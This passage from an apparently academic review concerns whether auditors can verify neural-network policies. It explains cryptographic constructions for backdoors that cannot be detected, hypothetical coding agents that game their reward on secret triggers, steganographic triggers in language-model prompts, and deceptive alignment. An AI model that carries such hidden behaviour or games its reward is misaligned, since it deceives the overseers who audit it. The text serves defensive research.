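Agents raise a related difficulty, because each action changes what the policy observes next. Bournez and colleagues model this loop by feeding a narrow ReLU network's output back in as its next input. They ask whether any starting point leads to a given region within T steps. The problem is NP-complete when T is no larger than the length of the problem's description. If the description gives T in binary, thirty digits can stand for a billion steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on the number of steps, it is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every network.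 The undecidability result uses the endless digits of exact real numbers as memory, so it doesn't apply to a network of fixed size that stores its numbers to finite precision.

Rice proved in 1953 that when programs have no limit on time or memory, no algorithm can decide any property of what they compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to safe behaviour, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a similar result by Agarwal. For example, a policy could run an arbitrary program and game its reward only if that program stops. An algorithm that detected all such gaming could also decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an AI system cannot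 be both fully general and lastingly certifiable as safe, but grants that an auditor may be able to verify one fixed finite system. This concession weakens the conclusion considerably. Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that judges all programs, but a developer could deploy only programs that come with a proof, and require a new proof after every modification.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst case?

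These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks constructed to encode formulas rather than trained networks. Großmann, who uses such results to argue that alignment is unsolvable, also notes that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Training might produce networks that are much easier to check, and *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* mentions a conjecture that detection is easy in the average case.

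There is some evidence that the time needed to verify a network depends heavily on how it was trained. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes exact verification by integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Verification was fast for networks trained with a method designed to make guarantees easier, and much slower for networks trained normally. Another training method aimed directly at fast verification, but it made the networks perform worse.

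Another reason for hope is that the hard instances might be fragile. The weights of the clause-counting network are fractions chosen to fit together, and training would never reproduce them exactly. If slight random changes to the weights made the network easy to check, hard networks would be rare exceptions. Spielman and Teng (2004) developed *smoothed analysis* to test for this kind of fragility. An adversary chooses the instance, random noise perturbs its numbers, and the analyst calculates the average running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this method to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow on specially constructed problems.

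Soltanalian shows that exact verification remains hard even when small random noise is added to a network's weights and constants. These start between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. If a verifier always gave the right answer and its running time, averaged over the noise, was polynomial for every starting network, then randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most theorists think is impossible.

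The proof must ensure that the noise doesn't change the answer. If even the best assignment fails one clause, the output misses the threshold by a fixed amount, but the total noise grows with the number of weights and eventually exceeds that amount. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem that Håstad proved in 2001. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas with a satisfying assignment from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest output is then either m or at most 0.9m, so a threshold of 0.95m leaves a margin of 0.05m on each side. The noise can also shift the output by an amount proportional to m, but its largest possible effect is on average only a little over half the margin. The noisy network therefore gives the same answer as the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

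A numerical experiment in the paper shows why the wide margin is necessary. Soltanalian measured the noise level at which a simple bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time. As the network became 128 times larger, this level stayed close to 0.0011 when the margin grew with the network, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin depended on a single failing clause.

This answers only part of the objection. It shows that hard networks don't depend on exact coincidences among their weights, but an adversary still chooses the starting network, and the noise is tiny compared with the weights. Training is a different process from adding noise to an adversary's design. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict verification time on trained networks, and that training may create margins that make verification easy. The theorem also covers only verifiers that always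 return a verdict. A verifier that sometimes returns no verdict can be fast and still be useful when it does return one.

### What verifiers can do

Most exact verifiers first compute bounds on the value of each unit over a whole region of inputs. If the upper bound on the output is below the threshold, the property holds throughout the region. If it isn't, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be either on or off, treats the two cases separately and computes tighter bounds in each. Splitting on k undecided units can produce 2^k cases, which is why these verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

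The clause-counting network shows why simple bounds often fail. Over the full range of inputs, each literal unit adds at most 1 to the output and the subtracted term is at least 0, so the bound for each clause is 3. The true maximum is 1, but this bound treats the units as independent and doesn't account for the subtraction that three true literals switch on. With three clauses, the bound on the output is 9, far above the threshold of 3, so the verifier has to split cases even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

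Early exact methods were limited to small networks. Katz and colleagues introduced one such verifier, Reluplex, in 2017. According to Salman and colleagues, it could take several hours to find the smallest change to one example that alters the decision of a network with five inputs and 300 units. Researchers have held an annual competition since 2020 to compare newer tools. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. A typical task is to prove that no small change to the pixels of a particular image alters the label a classifier gives it.

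*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with case splitting on graphics processors, won both times. The 2026 tasks included image classification networks, among them a vision transformer. The time limits for a set of related tasks could total at most six hours, and each tool ran on a single rented machine. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely out of its reach.

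The competition's scoring reflects the difference between NP and co-NP. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools give conflicting answers, the organisers take the offending input from the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. There is no equally quick way to check that no violation exists. Even the quick test can be ambiguous, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers round numbers. An input very close to the threshold may violate a property in theory but satisfy it when the network runs, or the other way round. The organisers tightened their rules for such cases for 2026, but they acknowledge that the results still depend on the software that runs the network.

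Some tools provide a weaker guarantee. NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, included a statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Wurm describes a procedure by Pham and Sun that combines sampling with computed bounds to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate. This is closer to what an auditor of reward gaming needs, but like sampling in general, it doesn't provide certainty about every input.

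A larger obstacle is that a verifier needs the property written as a formula. For the clause-counting policy, the formula is that the output stays below m. For a coding agent, it would have to describe every program that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. A developer who had such a formula could often have rewarded the right behaviour directly. The competition's tasks avoid this problem because "the label stays the same" is easy to write down. Verifying a policy only against its proxy reward would certify that it scores highly, which is also true of a policy that games its reward.

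### Proofs based on how a network works

General-purpose verifiers make little use of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether explaining how a network works could shorten a proof about it. They trained very small transformers, from 151 random starting points, to output the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The most direct proof method is to run the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional position multiplies that by 64.

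A shorter proof follows the steps of the computation. It might show that attention concentrates on the largest number, then that the rest of the network outputs whichever number attention selects. The proof can check these claims on a few numbers at a time instead of on complete lists, so it needs far fewer steps. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation behind the proof described the model's computation more faithfully.

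These bounds concern the share of inputs that a model gets right, so they limit how often it fails but don't show that it never fails. Anyone can compute the task's intended objective, but even in this favourable setting the researchers had trouble with the parts of the weights that their explanations left out. Each part had only a small effect, but a proof has to allow for the worst case in every one, and these worst cases compound through the network.

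## Can a network hide a second behaviour from someone who reads its weights?

A worst-case theorem proves that some networks are hard to inspect, but those may not be the networks an auditor meets. Cryptographers can build networks that are typically hard to inspect, because they choose a secret at random. The simplest secret is a password. Suppose a developer adds a rule to a coding agent so that, when a request contains a particular 256-bit string, the agent writes a program that passes the tests by looking up the answers. An auditor who can only run the agent has almost no chance of guessing the string, but one who can read the weights may find the rule and the password in it.

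A hidden behaviour that appears only on special inputs is a *backdoor*. Since 2022, cryptographers have shown that a dishonest trainer can prevent someone who reads the weights from finding the password that triggers a backdoor, and in some kinds of network can hide the backdoor's rule as well. In all these constructions someone plants the backdoor on purpose, so they don't show whether training on a proxy reward could produce anything similar.

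### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined the idea precisely in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the firm might also sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

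The definition uses three algorithms. The honest trainer runs *Train*, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer runs *Backdoor*, which takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can run *Activate*, which turns an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer, h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The definition fixes in advance how far x′ may be from x.

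The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns, whatever the source of the examples. *Black-box undetectability* requires this only for auditors who can query the classifier but not read its weights, and *white-box undetectability* requires it even for auditors who can read the weights.

Even under the weaker version, accuracy tests cannot reveal the backdoor. An auditor can measure accuracy by sampling, so any noticeable difference would make the backdoor detectable. If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must therefore do so too, and inputs that activate the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary use.

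Undetectability is also relative to Train, the honest training procedure whose output the theorems compare with a backdoored network. A backdoored network that is hard to distinguish from the networks produced by one procedure may be easier to distinguish from those produced by another. How much a result matters to an auditor therefore depends on whether anyone would train networks the way its honest procedure does.

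### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the password with a *digital signature*. A signer generates a private key and a public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message. A scheme is secure if an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even with the public key and valid signatures on messages of the forger's choice. Secure schemes exist if there are any *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

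The dishonest trainer starts with any classifier h and treats each input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y and a string σ the length of a signature. The backdoored classifier h̃ checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y. If it is, h̃ gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise it gives the same answer as h. The private signing key is the backdoor key. Its holder can take any input, set y to the desired answer and replace σ with a valid signature on w and y, leaving w unchanged.

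The same method works for a policy. A coding agent could pursue the intended objective on every ordinary request, but write a table of answers that passes the tests when a request ends with a valid signature on the rest of its text. Whoever holds the private key could then make the agent game its reward on any task.

If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient auditor will almost never find a request on which this agent behaves differently from its honest version. An auditor who could find one with noticeable probability would let a forger obtain a valid signature without the private key. The forger could build the backdoored agent from the public key alone, because the agent only checks signatures and never makes them, and then give it to the auditor and wait for the request. That request would have to contain a valid signature, because the two versions give identical answers to all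 other requests. Under a secure scheme, an efficient forger almost never succeeds in this way.

The proof holds even if the auditor has every weight of the agent, not just black-box access to it. Reading the weights therefore doesn't help an efficient auditor find a request on which the agent games its reward, although such requests exist and anyone could check one by running the agent on it. This hardness result holds for almost every key the dishonest trainer might generate, whereas the result for the clause-counting network in the previous section concerned only the worst-case formula.

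Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is *non-replicable*. Someone who has watched the agent cheat on many signed requests still can't create a new signed request, because each signature works only for its own request, whereas a password could be reused by anyone who had seen it once.

The construction does not hide the signature check. The network needs an extra part that verifies signatures alongside the ordinary computation, and a switch near the output that lets the result of the check override that computation. A reader of the weights may recognise both. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Kim describes the bluntest version as Python code that reads "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different."

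A trainer could make the signature check less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check certain signatures, so the check adds no depth to a network that already has four layers. They suggest that the result would look more like an ordinary trained network, but they have not proved that a reader would miss the check. An auditor who finds it can reject the agent without having seen it cheat.

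### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

To fool a reader of the weights, a dishonest trainer needs every weight to look as if the honest procedure had produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for *random Fourier features*, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i multiplies the d coordinates of the input x by d random numbers, written as a vector gᵢ, and adds up the products to get gᵢ·x. It then adds a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1 and takes a cosine. The network's answer is the sign of

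w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + ... + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

The honest trainer draws every entry of every gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then trains only the output weights w₁ to wₘ.

The dishonest trainer first chooses a secret vector s. Each gᵢ then comes from a distribution that looks Gaussian, except that gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −12.5. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds s to the input. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, this adds 7π to the angle inside the cosine. That is an odd number of half turns, so the cosine keeps its size but changes sign. The same happens in all m units, so the whole sum changes sign and the answer flips. (The products are not exactly half-integers, so the proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.)

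The dishonest trainer needs to change only the random number generator and can otherwise follow the honest procedure, using the agreed data and any method of learning the output weights. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

If we plot the honest vectors as points, they form a round, fuzzy cloud. The planted ones form a cloud of thin parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only along the direction of s. In three dimensions, we could rotate the cloud until they appeared, but hundreds of dimensions have far too many directions to try.

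Many backdoor detection methods are *spectral*: they look for directions in which data vary unusually much or unusually little. They fail here because the variance along s is almost exactly what it would be without the backdoor. The secret vector s changes k coordinates of the input and has length 2√k, so for an honest gᵢ the product gᵢ·s has a standard deviation of 2√k, or 20 if k is 100. The layers are one unit apart, so about forty of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre. Moving each value to the nearest layer therefore has almost no effect on the mean or the variance. The pattern is in the fractional part of gᵢ·s, which nobody can compute without knowing s.

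The proof relies on the presumed difficulty of *continuous learning with errors*, which amounts to telling layered clouds of points from ordinary Gaussian ones, because showing that one family of tests fails would not rule out a better test. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield efficient quantum algorithms for standard problems about lattices. A *lattice* is the grid of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two distinct lattice points, to within a factor that may grow polynomially with the dimension. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for high dimensions, even on a quantum computer. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the difficulty of such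 problems.

This result turns worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. An algorithm that recognised typical layered clouds would solve the lattice problems for every lattice, including the hardest. The hardness also applies to networks, because anyone given a set of vectors of unknown origin can carry out the rest of the training honestly. This produces an honest network if the vectors are Gaussian and a backdoored one if they are layered. An efficient test that told the networks apart would also tell the vectors apart, which the lattice assumption rules out.

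With unlimited time, an auditor could search for s, the vector that reverses all the network's cosines at once. An honest network almost certainly has no such vector, because it has many more units than input coordinates. But no efficient auditor can tell the two kinds of network apart, so any efficient audit that rejects every network with such a vector must also reject almost all honest networks.

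Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption. Both constructions apply to shallow networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Most deep networks adjust all their weights in training, and Quanta Magazine notes that this might erase a pattern planted in the initial randomness. Anyone who has both an original input and its backdoored version can also subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to activate the backdoor on any other input.

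### Networks that are already unreadable

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a trainer can hide the signature check itself using *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit, which is made of simple logical operations, into an unreadable form that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that such obfuscators exist under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

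Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the signature construction but concluded that this guarantee was too weak, because it covers only circuits that agree on every input. The honest and backdoored agents disagree on signed requests. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. Their backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature and a seed that the generator stretches into a particular string R, which the trainer has stored in the circuit.

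The argument compares the honest circuit with the backdoored one through a third circuit, in which R is truly random. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the strings of R's length, so a random R is almost certainly not among them. In that case, no input satisfies the second condition, so none can trigger the backdoor. The third circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable once both circuits have the same size.

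If the random R is replaced with the generator's output on a secret seed, anyone who knows the seed and can sign can open the backdoor. No efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from a random string, so none can tell this circuit from the earlier one, in which the backdoor could not open. It follows that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from the honest one, even by reading every weight.

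Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a hard logical formula cannot replace the generator in the proof. With a formula, the backdoor would open to anyone who supplied a satisfying assignment, and could never open if the formula had none. But NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and for any particular formula that has a satisfying assignment, there is a trivial algorithm with that assignment built in. The proof needs instances that are hard on average, and nobody has shown that satisfiability provides them under its usual worst-case assumption.

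The second behaviour can be any circuit of reasonable size, so a network could contain an entire second policy. The construction also extends to language models, but text lacks the low-order digits that a person can change unnoticed in an image or a financial record. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore hide the seed and signature in the wording of the prompt using *steganography*, the practice of concealing a message inside an innocent-looking one. They assume that a suitable steganographic method exists.

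This result is much stronger than the one for random Fourier features in that it allows any training method and the backdoor is non-replicable. But its honest trainer takes an unusual step after training, which is to convert the network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues defend this as a way for a company to protect its trade secrets and training data. However, an auditor can see that a network has been obfuscated this way and could insist on receiving the version from before obfuscation. The theorem doesn't show that a backdoor would be hard to find in that earlier version. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

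### When the honest network has the same weakness

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for deep networks without obfuscation, and against auditors with unlimited computing power. The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent Gaussian draws, and training leaves them unchanged.
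- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*. If two inputs are a certain distance apart after the first layer, their final outputs are at least α and at most β times that distance apart, for some fixed positive α and β. The later layers can therefore neither merge different points nor drive neighbouring points far apart. The ratio β/α is the *distortion*.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

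The key is a vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1, chosen so that Az is almost zero. When z is added to any input x, the first layer gives A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost the same as Ax, and the later layers can magnify the difference by at most a factor of β. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although they differ in every coordinate. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a *collision*. It is the reverse of the loan example, in which a slight change to the input changed the answer.

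To plant the key, the dishonest trainer chooses z at random, then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, conditioned on its product with z being at most κ√n in size, where κ is set to about 2^(−n/m). The rows of an honest matrix would all meet this bound for a particular z with only a minute probability, so one might expect planted matrices to look very different from honest ones.

Planted and honest matrices look nearly the same because honest matrices also have vectors z that make all m products small. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, and each works for an honest matrix with probability roughly κᵐ, so the expected number that work is about 2ⁿκᵐ. This is about 1 when κ is 2^(−n/m), and it grows exponentially with m if κ is a suitable constant factor larger. Planting makes a matrix more likely in proportion to how many such vectors it has. The main technical result is that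 this number varies so little between honest matrices that planting barely changes their distribution.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining difference by *total variation distance*, the largest gap that any test, however slow, can achieve between its probabilities of flagging a backdoored network and an honest one. They prove that this distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The bound applies to the whole network because the two trainers do the same thing after drawing A.

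For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the bound √(m/n) is about 3%. Cryptographers normally require a gap that shrinks faster than any power of n, and this one does not. A simple test, adding up the squares of all the entries of A, shows that the bound is nearly as low as it can be. The sum averages a billion for an honest matrix and about a thousand less for a planted one, because each row of a planted matrix has almost no component in the direction of z. But the sum varies by about 45,000 from one honest matrix to the next, so a shortfall of a thousand is very weak evidence against any single network.

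### What the key is worth

A key is of little use to its holder if outsiders can do just as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the *strength* of a backdoor. Take the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, and divide it by the largest distance that the key holder ever gets from x and x + z. The key gives an advantage if the result is greater than 1. They prove that the strength is at least of order

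2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

apart from smaller factors. With the same n and m as before, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹ and √(nm) is about 32,000, so the key remains enormously powerful even if the distortion is large.

The proof resembles the argument about forged signatures. Suppose an efficient outsider found a collision, meaning two inputs with almost the same output. The later layers can't bring distant points together, so the two inputs must have been close after the first layer. The difference between the inputs is then a vector of fairly small whole numbers that A sends almost to zero. Earlier work showed that finding such a vector for a random Gaussian matrix is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. Because planted and honest networks are so similar, an outsider who could find collisions in planted networks could also find them in honest ones, which would break the assumption that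 these lattice problems are hard.

The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features does badly by this standard. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is less than one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently produce more powerful adversarial examples than the key holder can. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

A rough calculation suggests why. The secret vector s has length 2√k, which grows with the number of coordinates it changes. A random change to the input of length 1 is enough to shift the angle in a typical cosine by about a full turn, which scrambles the sum. An outsider who tries several such changes can therefore expect one to flip the answer. Inputs to this kind of network are much closer to the decision boundary than √d, which is roughly the general limit on that distance for classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues used that limit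 as the size of change needed to fool a network without a key when they argued that their planted changes were far smaller.

The proof of undetectability still holds, since the honest and backdoored networks remain indistinguishable. But the practical threat is smaller than it seemed, because an attacker would not need to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction is less vulnerable to this criticism, because if the original classifier has no adversarial examples of its own, only the holder of the private key can produce them for the backdoored version.

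The 2026 theorem's guarantees also hold only for large networks. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a demonstration model on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57, and the formula for strength gives less than 0.02 even before dividing by the distortion. The theorem therefore guarantees neither concealment nor an advantage for this model.

In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted vector produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that any of three search algorithms found. Making the vector this powerful required a κ far smaller than the theorem allows, and the planted matrices are then no longer statistically close to honest ones. The paper suggests it is plausible that efficient tests would still fail to distinguish the planted matrices from honest ones, but leaves the question open.

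### A secret that is not in the weights

In the signature and Fourier constructions, the backdoored network has a property that the honest one lacks, and an auditor with unlimited time could find it. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, the auditor could still try every vector z until one worked, but the same search would almost certainly succeed on an honest network, so finding z would not be evidence that anyone had planted it.

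The two networks are nearly identical, but the trainer of one knows z. Whether a network "has a backdoor" in this sense depends on how someone made it and what they remember, which nobody can recover by inspecting the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove they trained the network, since nobody else could have found it.

If every network of a certain type has dangerous inputs that only its trainer could know, an auditor gains nothing by sorting those networks into clean and backdoored ones. The more useful questions are whether anyone can supply those inputs, and whether they would still work if the auditor controlled the random numbers in training or added noise to the inputs.

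The collisions in the 2026 construction are much more limited than hidden reward gaming. They make a network treat two different inputs alike, whereas the signature and obfuscation constructions let the trainer choose what the network does. A policy that picks one of a few actions can't meet the second constraint, because it must give the same output for many different inputs. Collisions in such a policy would be trivial to find and useless to a key holder. The theorem suits networks that turn each input into a long list of numbers for another program to compare. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain other kinds of control with the same statistical concealment. They also mention 2026 work on modern image classifiers that relies on different assumptions and offers computational or empirical support for undetectability instead of a statistical guarantee.

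## Do results about planted backdoors apply to gaming learned in training?

The constructions in the previous section all require someone to choose a secret and build the network around it. A policy that learned to game its reward has no such designer. Its developer wanted it to behave well, and gradient descent adjusted its weights in small steps to increase a proxy reward.

The theorems also concern a different question, whether somebody tampered with the training. If the honest procedure optimises a flawed proxy and produces a policy that games its reward, that policy counts as honest in the theorems. An auditor may be sure that nobody tampered with a learned policy and still need to know whether it games its reward.

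The theorems rule out an efficient audit that works on every network, including maliciously designed ones, but an efficient audit may still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### Training as the adversary

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* makes the bluntest case for applying the theorems to learned behaviour. It argues that ordinary training could by coincidence produce any backdoor that somebody can insert by fine-tuning, so only intention, which it calls a fuzzy concept, separates planted backdoors from learned ones. This is right about what is possible, but an auditor also needs to know what is likely. For example, some setting of the weights checks digital signatures, but ordinary training is extremely unlikely to arrive at it.

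Christiano, Hilton and colleagues draw the analogy more cautiously in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They are concerned about *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and to stop when the cues are missing. Such a system resembles a backdoored network because it matches a fully cooperative one except on inputs that are rare in training. In the analogy, the training process is the attacker. This is a worst-case assumption, made because nobody can describe exactly which networks gradient descent will produce. A defence that worked against every attacker would also work against training.

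In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, giving his own views, adds that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". Nature has not optimised the inputs this way, so he would accept sampling to learn about the inputs but not about the model.

The main argument against the analogy is that gradient descent has no signing key. A policy that games only when a request carries a valid signature earns nothing extra in training, because no training request carries one. Training reinforces behaviour that has raised the reward, so learned gaming should begin in situations that occurred in training. The policy may then generalise the gaming to situations that the auditor's tests don't include, but those situations need not be as hard to find as a valid signature is to forge.

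Gradient descent may also be unable to build cryptographic machinery, because it works by small improvements and a partly built signature check brings no improvement. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated circuits in their hardness proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. They also note that an auditor of a learned policy may have the training data and a record of the whole training process, whereas a dishonest trainer would hide the equivalent information.

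### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues define a game between an attacker and a defender to find out when defence is possible. The game uses a class of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
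4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can sample its answers on inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In the coding example, f would be an agent that pursues the intended objective, and f* would be an agent that behaves nearly the same way but games its reward on request x*.

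The defender judges a particular input while the system is in use, instead of inspecting the network in advance. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that advance inspection can fail. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker must supply it to use the backdoor. The defender also doesn't have to evaluate the intended objective. Predicting f's answer on the input is enough, because f* gives the opposite answer on its trigger.

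Defence would be hopeless if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions which one had the backdoor.

The order of the steps also matters, because the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose the f that answers 1 on x*, and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would then have a function that answers 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. In the actual game, f almost certainly answers 0 on the trigger, so f* has to answer 1 there. The defender wins almost every time by raising the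 alarm whenever the answer is 1.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on those inputs. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

For example, a threshold function on the number line outputs 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to its left. Threshold functions can produce either output on a single point, but given two points, none of them outputs 1 on the left point and 0 on the right point. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1. The VC dimension of neural networks is typically at least on the order of the number of weights.

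Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender's chance of winning is ½ or 1 − Θ(dε), whichever is larger. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε is far below 1/d. Their full proof gives explicit constants: the best chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below ½. For d = 1,000,000, these formulas give the following limits:

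| Share of inputs on which f and f* may disagree (ε) | Win rate the defender can guarantee | Upper limit on the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set. Suppose D is uniform over d shattered inputs and f gives a random pattern of answers on them. The attacker flips the answer on x*. The new pattern is equally random, so the defender cannot tell from it whether an answer was flipped. The attack changes the answer on only one of the d inputs, so defence fails when ε reaches about 1/d.

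The defender wins by relearning the function and taking a vote. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a prediction method in 1994 that uses a function's answers on m − 1 random inputs to predict its answer on another random input, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender applies this method to samples from the function they received and compares the prediction with that function's actual answer on the given input. They repeat this with fresh samples and flag the input if most predictions differ from the actual answer.

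With d = 1,000,000 and ε of one in a billion, the proof sets m to about 200 million. Two things can then spoil a prediction:

- The samples may include an input on which f* disagrees with f. This happens in at most a fifth of the repetitions, because 200 million times one billionth is 0.2. The samples are independent, so with enough repetitions these bad votes almost never amount to a quarter of the total.
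- The prediction may fail even with correct samples. This has a probability of at most d/m, or 0.5%. Voting may not help here, because every repetition could fail on the same difficult input. The chance that a quarter or more of the votes fail in this way is at most four times 0.5%, or 2%.

The defender therefore misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time. A similar calculation bounds false alarms at 1%. The average of the two is 1.5%, which gives the 98.5% in the table. The proof requires a random trigger because the 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one on which the predictions fail.

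### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem gives no practical defence. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence, provided ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial in the input length and the allowed failure rate.

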